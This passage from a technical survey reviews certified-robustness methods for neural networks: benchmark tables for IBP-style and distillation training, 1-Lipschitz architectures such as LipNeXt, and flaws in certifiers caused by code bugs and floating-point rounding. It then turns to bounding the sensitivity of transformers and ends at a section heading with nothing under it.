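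*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which keeps the teacher out of the interval calculation. AD-CERT replaces the adversarial loss in the MTL-IBP formula with a measure of how far the student's probabilities for an attacked image differ from the teacher's for the original. This gives the student a finite target, whereas the ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin grows. When Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT and CC-DIST in the same setup, AD-CERT was on average 3.52 points higher in certified accuracy and 1.69 points lower in clean accuracy. But their version of CC-DIST certified only 59.80% at 2/255, well below De Palma's own result, and they acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

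### The record from 2018 to 2026

Each cell in this table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. The figures are the first published for each method, except in the 2025 row, for which *CTBENCH* retuned MTL-IBP. The top row shows the results of ordinary training on the seven-layer network that most of these methods use.

| Year | Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
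|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 91.27 / – | 91.27 / – | 47.96 / – |
| 2018 | Stability penalty | 61.12 / 45.93 | 40.45 / 20.27 | – |
| 2018 | Training on provable bounds | 68.28 / 53.89 | – | – |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 46.29 / 33.38 | 25.62 / 17.93 |
| 2021 | IBP with better initialization | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 25.92 / 17.87 |
| 2022 | SortNet (sorting instead of ReLU) | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |
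| 2023 | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 28.85 / 20.46 |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 37.56 / 26.09 |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP, tuned again | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| Feb. 2026 | CC-DIST | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| June 2026 | AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

The two 2026 methods are still 10 to 12 points below the clean accuracy of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, and 36 to 38 points below it at 8/255. The gap on Tiny ImageNet is only 4 to 8 points, but the ordinary network is wrong more than half the time there. The gap nearly disappears on MNIST, an easy task. At radius 0.1, Mao and colleagues' *CTBENCH* reports 99.18% clean accuracy for MTL-IBP, against 99.50% for ordinary training. The gap is wider on a harder task, classifying ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels into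 1,000 categories. At radius 1/255, De Palma's student networks averaged 28.62% clean and 14.12% certified accuracy, while a teacher network without certified training had 40.30% clean accuracy.

Much of the accuracy loss comes from making robustness provable, on top of the loss from robustness itself. The most accurate adversarially trained network in *CTBENCH* has 89.18% clean accuracy at 2/255, 2 points below ordinary training, and the 2026 certified methods lose another 8 to 10. At 8/255, adversarial training loses 12 points and certified training another 24 to 25. In one exception to this pattern, De Palma and colleagues found that pure IBP could withstand attacks better than a strong form of adversarial training at large radii on CIFAR-10.

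A better verifier would not help much at the larger radius, 8/255. *CTBENCH* reports a certified accuracy of 35.41% for MTL-IBP at that radius, and 36.02% of the images withstand attack, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.61 points. At 2/255, it could add up to 3.28 points.

### How much of the trend survives fair tuning

Comparing individual published results can mislead, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front is the set of its results that no other result of that method beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. They found these fronts by automatically searching over the learning rate, the training schedule, the attack and the balance between losses. They ran three searches of 100 trials each for every method on each benchmark. Fast incomplete verifiers guided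 the search, and α,β-CROWN then checked a selection of the best networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Older methods improved a lot. The arrows in this table lead from the first published clean and certified accuracies to a comparable point on the new front:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 → 71.40 / 55.54 | 48.94 / 34.97 → 52.59 / 35.09 | 25.92 / 17.87 → 34.24 / 20.79 |
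| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 → 76.78 / 59.86 | 46.29 / 33.38 → 55.11 / 33.77 | 25.62 / 17.93 → 32.38 / 20.71 |
| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 → 81.96 / 64.11 | 52.38 / 35.13 → 54.93 / 34.96 | 28.85 / 20.46 → 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 → 79.95 / 63.99 | 53.35 / 35.44 → 55.29 / 34.49 | 37.56 / 26.09 → 39.80 / 30.45 |

Early versions of IBP and CROWN-IBP moved gradually from the ordinary loss to the certified one. Later researchers dropped this step as unnecessary, but both methods did better with it in the search, and restoring it produced some of these gains. The search also showed that SABR tends to be best when clean accuracy matters most and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy does, at least at the smaller radii.

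The retuned results also make the distillation records look less impressive. SABR at 2/255 is now within half a point of CC-DIST on both clean and certified accuracy, which Kaulen and colleagues treat as a tie because repeated training runs vary by about that much. On Tiny ImageNet, another retuned MTL-IBP network has 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 0.31 points lower than AD-CERT's, but its certified accuracy is 2.48 points higher. Distillation did help in De Palma's matched comparison, but careful tuning of older methods can help as much or more.

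All these scores are probably higher than the networks would achieve on new images. Researchers in this field commonly choose training settings based on test-set results, as both De Palma and Kaulen and colleagues did for their main results. Kaulen and colleagues then repeated their CIFAR-10 searches, choosing the settings on a held-out fifth of the training images instead. At 2/255 every resulting front was strictly worse on the test images, and at 8/255 almost all were. Setting aside training images can itself lower accuracy, so tuning on the test set may not explain the whole difference. Such tuning affects all the methods, so it distorts their absolute scores more than the comparisons between them.

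Verifying the selected MTL-IBP and SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,311 and 1,585 hours, respectively. A limit of 100 seconds per image would have reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours and left nearly the same networks on the fronts.

The new results show roughly how much of the improvement came from better tuning and how much from better methods. At 2/255, retuned MTL-IBP has 13.1 points more clean accuracy and 11.1 points more certified accuracy than IBP as published in 2021. Retuning IBP alone accounts for 4.6 and 2.7 of those points, respectively. The remaining gain of about 8.5 points on each measure comes from a better method, which combines attacks with intervals. On Tiny ImageNet, the same calculation attributes 5.6 points of clean accuracy and 9.7 points of certified accuracy to the method. These are rough estimates, since other points on the fronts would give somewhat different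 numbers.

At a perturbation radius of 8/255, MTL-IBP has almost no advantage over IBP. After retuning, its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher than IBP's, but its certified accuracy is 0.6 points lower. All four methods contribute to the combined Pareto front, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

The one large improvement at 8/255 came from SortNet, a different kind of network introduced in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022). Its neurons sort their inputs, and its scores can never change by more than the largest change to any pixel. If the correct score leads by more than 2ε, no permitted change can reverse the order, so certifying an input requires only one ordinary run of the network. SortNet's certified accuracy is 40.39%, 4.55 points above AD-CERT's, and its clean accuracy is also slightly higher. It does much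 worse than the best ReLU networks at the two smaller radii. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at 8/255, but the only evidence so far is that four years of better training losses have not closed the gap.

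## Layers with bounded sensitivity and their accuracy on images

SortNet has bounded sensitivity in the ℓ∞ norm, but most other networks built on this principle use the ℓ2 norm. These networks need no separate verifier, so they can be much larger than the networks a verifier can handle. The largest, LipNeXt, has 2 billion parameters, about 15 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification contest. However, it classifies only 57.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, fewer than much smaller ordinary networks do, and its certificates assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use.

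### From a margin to a safe radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If a network's list of scores has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, a change of length r in the image changes that list by at most L·r. The most efficient way to flip the answer is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, s. Together these two changes have length √2·s, so s can be at most L·r/√2, and the gap between the scores shrinks by at most 2s = √2·L·r. The answer cannot change while this is less than the margin, the gap between the two highest scores. This gives

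certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

Suppose L = 1 and a network scores an image 2.1 for "cat" and 1.8 for "dog". The margin is 0.3, so the certified radius is 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. Researchers usually report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. This image would count as certified only at 36/255. In the ℓ∞ norm the factor is 2 instead of √2, so SortNet's top score has to lead by more than 2ε.

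An ℓ2 change of 36/255 spread evenly over all pixel values moves each value by only 0.65 brightness levels in a CIFAR-10 image and by less than a tenth of a level in an ImageNet photograph.

A large margin does not show that a network is hard to fool unless L is also known. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 makes every margin 100 times larger, but the network still gives the same answer for every image and is just as easy to fool. L also grows 100-fold, so the formula gives the same radius as before. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, an ordinary 56-layer network, has a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 to the image reduces that margin to zero. Its Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or about 103. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only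 0.34.

### Why ordinary layers give loose bounds

Every standard ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard even for shallow networks, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*. The usual shortcut is to multiply the constants of the layers. ReLU has constant 1, and a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W has constant equal to the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

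The product can be far too large, because one layer may shrink the direction that another stretches. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but each has a spectral norm of 2 and the product is 4. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1 but the product is 4¹⁰, or about a million, which makes the certified radius about a million times too small.

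The problem persists even if training keeps the product small. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, at a radius of 0.141. The product bound certified 46.1% of test images and attacks changed the answer for at least 33.4%, which left about a fifth unresolved. Semidefinite programming, a form of optimization over matrices, gives tighter bounds by analysing all layers together, but ul Abdeen and colleagues note that the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

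The alternative is to use weight matrices for which the product is exact. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect vectors without stretching or shrinking them, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in one line in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*:

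‖Wx − Wy‖² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = ‖x − y‖²

A stack of any number of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1, which equals the product of the layers' constants. A network in which every layer has a constant of at most 1 is called a 1-Lipschitz network.

### Keeping weights orthogonal during training

An ordinary training step adds a small correction to each weight, and the corrected matrix is generally no longer orthogonal. Parseval networks (2017) counter this by adding a penalty to the loss for each weight matrix:

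(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because training balances the penalty against the rest of the loss, the weights end up only close to orthogonal, and the small errors accumulate across layers. If each of 50 layers can stretch a vector by 1%, the product of their constants is 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, and every certified radius shrinks by 39%. LiResNet (2023), the first of these networks with useful results on ImageNet, also uses a penalty, applied to an estimate of the product of its layers' constants.

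Parameterization avoids the competition by training an unrestricted matrix θ and using a fixed formula to turn θ into the layer's weights. In the formulas below, A stands for θ − θᵀ.

| Method | Weights used | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Orthogonal; requires inverting a matrix |
| Exponential, or SOC (2021) | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | Orthogonal if the series is complete; in practice it stops early |
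| AOL (2022) | θD^(−1/2), where D is diagonal and holds the row sums of \|θᵀθ\| | Constant of at most 1; requires no inverse, but is not always orthogonal |
| BRO (2025) | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Orthogonal; θ has fewer columns than rows, so the matrix to invert is smaller |

In a 2 × 2 example of the Cayley formula, if θ has rows (7, 0.8) and (0.3, −2), then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), because the diagonal entries cancel. The formula then gives a matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which turns the vector (5, 0) into (3, 4), also of length 5. Any other 2 × 2 θ also gives a rotation, so training can change θ freely. However, Luo and colleagues point out that the formula cannot produce orthogonal matrices that exactly reverse some vector, such as a half-turn or a reflection.

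Most image networks use convolutions, which slide one small grid of weights across the image. To make a convolution orthogonal, Cayley and BRO layers use a Fourier transform to split the image into patterns of different frequencies, apply the formula to the matrix for each frequency, and transform the result back. The exponential method avoids these two extra transforms per layer, but has to compute its series again for every image.

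*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) changes the training step. It multiplies W by exp(Δ) instead of adding a correction to W. Here exp stands for the series in the table, and Δ is a small matrix with Δᵀ = −Δ. Both W and exp(Δ) are orthogonal, so the new weights are orthogonal too. The set of orthogonal matrices is a manifold, a kind of curved surface, and this method stays on it.

Computing the full exponential at every step would be slow, but large networks train with small steps, so a few terms of its series are enough. For the smallest steps, LipNeXt uses I + Δ + Δ²/2, and each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. Cutting off the series makes the matrices drift slightly from orthogonality. For a turn of 0.03 radians in two dimensions, the shortened series lengthens every vector by about one part in 10 million, which would add up to 0.1% after 10,000 updates. So after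 each pass through the training data, LipNeXt replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without these resets, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 falls from 73.2% to 72.3%.

LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Its layers represent an image as many channels, each a grid with one number per position. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if exactly one of its weights is nonzero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the grid and possibly flip the sign of its numbers. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%. The design also avoids attention, whose standard form has no finite Lipschitz constant.

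### Preserving and enlarging the margin

ReLU never magnifies a difference between inputs, but it can shrink or erase one. For example, it turns both −1 and −3 into 0. Over many layers, these losses can make a network's actual sensitivity much lower than its bound of 1. The margins shrink too, but the certificate still uses the bound of 1, so the certified radius is smaller than it could be.

Sorting avoids this loss. GroupSort divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group from largest to smallest. MinMax does this for groups of two, so (2, 5) becomes (5, 2). This only reorders the values, so the vector's length stays the same. LipNeXt uses a simpler function, β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Combined with orthogonal matrices, β-Abs can reproduce MinMax. For example, 2 and 5 have a sum of 7 and an absolute difference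 of 3, and (7 + 3)/2 = 5 and (7 − 3)/2 = 2 give the two numbers in sorted order. The choice between the two functions has little effect on accuracy here. LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 85.0% with β-Abs on three-quarters of the channels and 84.4% with MinMax.

Preserving length doesn't by itself produce large margins. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins will give certified radii that are correct but close to zero. Such a network can't enlarge its margins by increasing its weights, as an ordinary network always can, so the loss has to specify how large a margin to aim for.

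GloRo (2021) adds an extra category for "not certified", whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. With L = 1 and a radius ε of 36/255, this adds 0.20. If "cat" scores 1.0 and "dog" 0.9, the extra category scores 1.1 and wins, so training treats the image as an error until "cat" leads by more than 0.20. EMMA, a loss introduced with LiResNet and also used for LipNeXt, focuses on widening the lead over whichever competitor is closest. BRONet (2025), a network built from BRO layers, uses a loss that gives less weight to images with a comfortable lead, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for the others.

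Training for larger margins raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. Among the networks Hu and colleagues compare that were trained without additional images, an AOL network from 2022 still has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255. It reaches 49.0%, against 45.9% for the better of two LipNeXt networks, but its clean accuracy is 71.6%, about 10 points below that LipNeXt network's.

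### Accuracy from 2021 to 2026

Each result in this table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, both in percent. Hu and colleagues collected the results for the 1-Lipschitz networks. Some of these networks trained on extra images made by a diffusion model, a type of AI image generator.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
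| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | No | 74.6 / 61.4 | 43.3 / 29.2 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | No | 71.6 / 64.0 | 43.7 / 33.7 |
| LiResNet (2024 version) | 83 million | No | 81.0 / 69.8 | 53.0 / 40.2 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | No | 81.6 / 70.6 | 54.3 / 40.2 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | No | 81.5 / 71.2 | 53.3 / 41.3 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | No | 85.0 / 73.2 | 57.4 / 44.1 |
| Cayley, newer and larger | 68 million | Yes | 86.7 / 77.7 | 61.1 / 48.7 |
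| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 / 78.3 | 61.6 / 49.1 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 / 81.7 | 63.6 / 55.2 |
| Best unconstrained networks by 2022 | Various | No, but pretrained on far more photographs | about 99.5 / – | about 96 / – |

The type of layer accounts for little of the progress. On CIFAR-10, a larger Cayley network trained with generated images gained 12.1 points of clean accuracy and 16.3 points of certified accuracy over the Cayley network of 2021. BRONet, which replaces the Cayley layers with BRO layers, added only 0.5 and 0.6 points to those results. Most of the improvement up to 2025 therefore came from some combination of data, size and training methods, although these figures don't separate their effects.

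Larger networks need the additional data. Without generated images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 but lowered it from 59.2% to 58.8% at 72/255 and from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training images that don't carry over to new ones. With generated images, increasing LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at all three radii.

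The largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 reaches 92.7% clean accuracy, nearly matching an ordinary ResNet-56, which gets about 93% without generated images. But ResNet-56 dates from 2015 and has fewer than a million parameters, and LipNeXt needs about 600 times as many. On CIFAR-100, LipNeXt is about 32 points below the best unconstrained networks.

The gap is larger on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and ε = 1. The second radius is more common in work on randomized smoothing, which certifies ordinary networks by adding noise. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

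| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet (2024 version) | 83 million | Yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

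An ordinary ResNet-50, with about 26 million parameters, classifies about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and by 2022 the best unconstrained networks had reached about 91%. The larger LipNeXt network has nearly 80 times as many parameters as ResNet-50 but scores 19 points lower. At a radius of 1, the gap in clean accuracy grows to 35 points, and LipNeXt can certify a correct answer for fewer than one in four photographs.

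LipNeXt's lead over earlier 1-Lipschitz networks also depends on the comparison. At a radius of 36/255, its certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of a BRONet that benefited from generated images but has 1/23 as many parameters. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt more than doubles LiResNet's clean accuracy and adds 8.2 points of certified accuracy, but it has about 40 times as many parameters.

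LipNeXt does make large networks faster to run. On a machine with eight H100 chips, one pass through ImageNet takes 8.9 minutes for the 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt, compared with 10.5 minutes for an 86-million-parameter BRONet. BRONet's Fourier transforms produce complex numbers, which training software can't process in the fastest low-precision formats.

### What width and depth add

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of size by training LipNeXt networks on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, with a radius of 1. They varied either the width (the number of channels) or the depth (the number of layers). The two networks in each row of this table have about the same number of parameters.

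| Parameters | Width, with 32 layers | Clean / certified | Layers, with width 2,048 | Clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 1,024 | 40.5 / 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 / 22.4 |
| 130 million | 1,456 | 43.5 / 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 / 24.7 |
| 256 million | 2,048 | 45.8 / 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 / 26.2 |
| 512 million | 2,896 | 48.5 / 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 / 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 51.7 / 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 / 26.8 |

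Each time Hu and colleagues doubled the number of parameters by widening the network, clean accuracy rose by 2.3 to 3.2 points and certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers helped much less once the network had 32. Going from 64 to 128 layers raised clean accuracy by half a point and slightly lowered certified accuracy.

It is uncertain exactly where depth stops helping, though. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues held the total at 1 billion parameters and found that 32 layers worked best. That experiment also lists a network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048, but at 50.1% clean and 28.9% certified accuracy instead of the 47.5% and 26.8% above. This discrepancy is larger than the gain from 32 to 128 layers in the table. Even the higher figures are below those of the 32-layer network with the same number of parameters, so adding width still looks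 better than adding depth.

The benefit of width may be starting to shrink in Hu and colleagues' largest networks, although they describe the gains from size as non-saturating. On the full ImageNet at a radius of 1, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 points of certified accuracy. Both gains were smaller than those from any doubling by width with 400 categories, but the harder task may explain the difference instead.

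### Certificates that turn out to be wrong

A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it is flawed. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) describe three flaws they found in the program published with GloRo. One was a bug in the calculation of Lipschitz constants for layers with very small weights. To exploit it, they took an MNIST network with no special robustness and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. This left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but GloRo's program computed a tiny Lipschitz constant and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the program had certified all 8,682.

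The program also certified at every radius any image whose scores were all equal, although the slightest change could alter the answer. The remaining flaw was that rounding could reduce the computed constant to zero if the weights were small enough.

Another weakness is power iteration, the method both GloRo and LiResNet use to estimate spectral norms. It repeatedly applies a matrix to a vector and measures how much the vector stretches. A matrix that doubles one number and leaves another unchanged has a norm of 2. Starting from (1, 1), power iteration gives 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997. Because these estimates approach the norm from below, stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Gram iteration replaces the matrix M with MᵀM at each step and computes a bound from the sum of the squared entries. For the same matrix it gives 2.24, then 2.03, then 2.001, so stopping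 early only makes the certified radius more conservative.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and proved it correct with Dafny, a language for verified software. On a normally functioning MNIST network, it certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's program. Correcting the flaws therefore makes almost no difference when nobody has manipulated the network. The flaws are dangerous because someone could exploit them to publish a network that looks robust but is not.

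Even a verified program can issue false certificates, because its proof applies only to a network that calculates exactly. Computers usually use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation to a limited number of digits. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) shows that this rounding invalidates the guarantees of many certification programs, and proposes calculating the radius with interval arithmetic to protect the certificate's own calculation from rounding errors. Murray examined the rounding that occurs when the network itself runs.

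Murray found that the verified program issued false certificates in float32, a standard format with 24 binary digits of precision. For ordinary networks, these appeared only at radii of about two millionths or less, and a search of the certified test images at the usual radii found none. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but float32 numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes fine detail. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified program certified 9,549 of them at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

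Murray corrects for rounding by calculating how much it could affect the scores, both for the original image and for any permitted change to it, and subtracting both amounts from the margin. In float32, this lowers certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the actual rounding errors against a more precise run of the network raises the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. The correction doesn't reduce certified accuracy in float64, which has 53 binary digits of precision, but it leaves no certificates in float16, which has 11.

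These tests covered small networks without convolutions, and the results raise a problem for LipNeXt that nobody has measured. LipNeXt trains quickly partly because it uses bfloat16, a format with only 8 binary digits. LiResNet sometimes fails in that format and has to use float32. But Murray's method gives no useful bound once a layer has 2^p inputs, where p is the number of binary digits, so the limit for bfloat16 is 256. The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt has layers with 5,792 inputs. Chips often add up a layer's products at higher precision, which would reduce the error, but Murray's analysis does not yet model this. Running the trained network in float32 or float64 would also reduce the error, but certification would be slower and use more memory.

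## Bounding the sensitivity of transformers and language models

Language models depend on attention layers, which the 1-Lipschitz networks with the best results on images don't contain. Researchers have found ways to bound the sensitivity of every part of a transformer. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) reports a language model of 145 million parameters whose sensitivity provably stayed below a chosen limit. The model predicted text only about half as accurately as an ordinary one when the limit was low, and a limit high enough to restore the accuracy was too large to certify anything.

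### Why attention has no fixed sensitivity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. The layers of a transformer then update these lists, and in the attention layers each token takes in information from the others. An attention layer uses trained weights to compute three lists for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token i, it gives every token j a score:

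score = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results, and d is the number of entries in each list. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with higher scores getting larger weights. The new list for token i is the average of all the values using these weights.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose there are three tokens, the numbers 0, 10 and −10, and that queries, keys and values all equal the tokens. The first token's scores are all 0, so it averages the three values equally and outputs 0. If the first token changes to 0.1, its scores become 0.01, 1 and −1, and its output rises to 5.8, which is 58 times the change in the input. If the other two tokens are 100 and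 −100, changing the first token by 0.01 moves its output by 58, about 5,800 times the change in the input. Moving the other tokens further apart raises this factor without limit.

Attention has a Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded in size. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. But Luo and colleagues note that the bound grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the text, and Kim and colleagues stress that knowing a constant exists does not help if it is enormous.

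Layer normalization and residual connections also make it hard to prove a small bound on a transformer's sensitivity. Layer normalization subtracts the mean from each number in a token's list and divides the result by the list's standard deviation, so if the numbers are almost equal, it magnifies tiny differences. Developers usually add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but with a constant of one millionth, the layer can still magnify a change 1,000 times. Residual connections add a block's output to its input. Even if the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and 24 such blocks in a row give a bound of 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

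### Replacing the unbounded parts

Kim and colleagues proposed scoring tokens by distance, using −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / √d instead of the dot product. Distant tokens then get almost no weight, so they cannot move the average far. In the example with 10 and −10, practically all of the first token's attention weight is on itself, and its output moves only from 0 to 0.1. The proof that sensitivity is bounded requires queries and keys to use the same weight matrix. The bound still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as log N in the ℓ∞ norm and as √N · log N in the ℓ2 norm.

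This change did little harm to performance in small language models that predict text one character at a time. With a fixed learning rate, ordinary attention reached its best loss of 1.017 with 8 layers, and distance-based attention reached its best loss of 1.008 with 12. Ordinary attention failed to train with more than 10 layers. Forcing each attention layer's constant down to 1 hurt performance more. With 4 layers, the loss rose to 1.135, compared with 1.032 for ordinary attention, and the constrained model needed 16 layers to reach 1.029. These experiments bounded only the attention layers, not the whole network.

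*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the other parts of an image transformer too. It scales queries, keys and values to a length of about 1 and subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. It also multiplies each block's output by a small factor, such as 0.1 or 0.2, before adding it to the input. A version with 24 million parameters classified 83.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, far more than the 57.0% of the largest LipNeXt. However, Qi and colleagues wanted stable training rather than certificates, and they guarantee the bound only at the start of training. The weights can grow freely afterwards.

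Newhouse and colleagues keep the dot product but divide it by d instead of √d, an idea from earlier work. They measure size by the root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared entry. If a query and a key both have an RMS of at most 1, their dot product is at most d. Dividing by d therefore keeps scores between −1 and 1, whereas dividing by √d allows scores of up to √d, or 8 when d is 64. For inputs of this size, attention has a bounded Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the output by 1/3 reduces that constant to 1.

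They also replace each residual connection with an average:

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x)

Here N is the number of layers. If the block has a constant of 1, so does the average, and adding layers no longer raises the bound. Finally, the design removes layer normalization and divides the network's activation function, a smooth variant of ReLU, by its maximum slope of 1.1289. All this works only if activations, the numbers that pass between layers, stay small, which requires the weights to stay small too.

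### Capping the weights during training

An optimizer is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into changes to the weights. With AdamW, a common choice, there is no fixed limit on how much an update can add to a matrix's spectral norm, its maximum stretch. Muon, a newer optimizer, makes each update stretch all directions about equally, by no more than the learning rate η. This turns weight decay, a standard technique that multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at every step, into a strict cap. If w is the spectral norm, the largest possible growth and the shrinkage cancel when

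w(1 − λη) + η = w, so w = 1/λ

With λ = 0.1, a matrix's norm can never exceed 10 if it starts below 10. Newhouse and colleagues also tested spectral normalization, which scales down the whole matrix, and a "soft cap", which mainly shrinks the directions that the matrix stretches too much.

In 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon reached lower losses with lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW did. For example, two CIFAR-10 networks had about 45% clean accuracy, but the one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. The Muon network was also more robust to adversarial attacks.

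Muon does not keep weights small without such a cap. In a GPT-style network that *Musec* (2026) examines, plain Muon let spectral norms reach 300 to 400, while clipping kept them below 10. The clipping was meant to stabilize training, so developers have a reason to control weights even if they don't care about certificates. But stability may not require a strict cap. *MuonGS* (2026) lets weights keep growing slowly, and in long training runs it produced better language models, with up to a billion parameters, than a rival version of Muon.

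### What an enforced bound costs a language model

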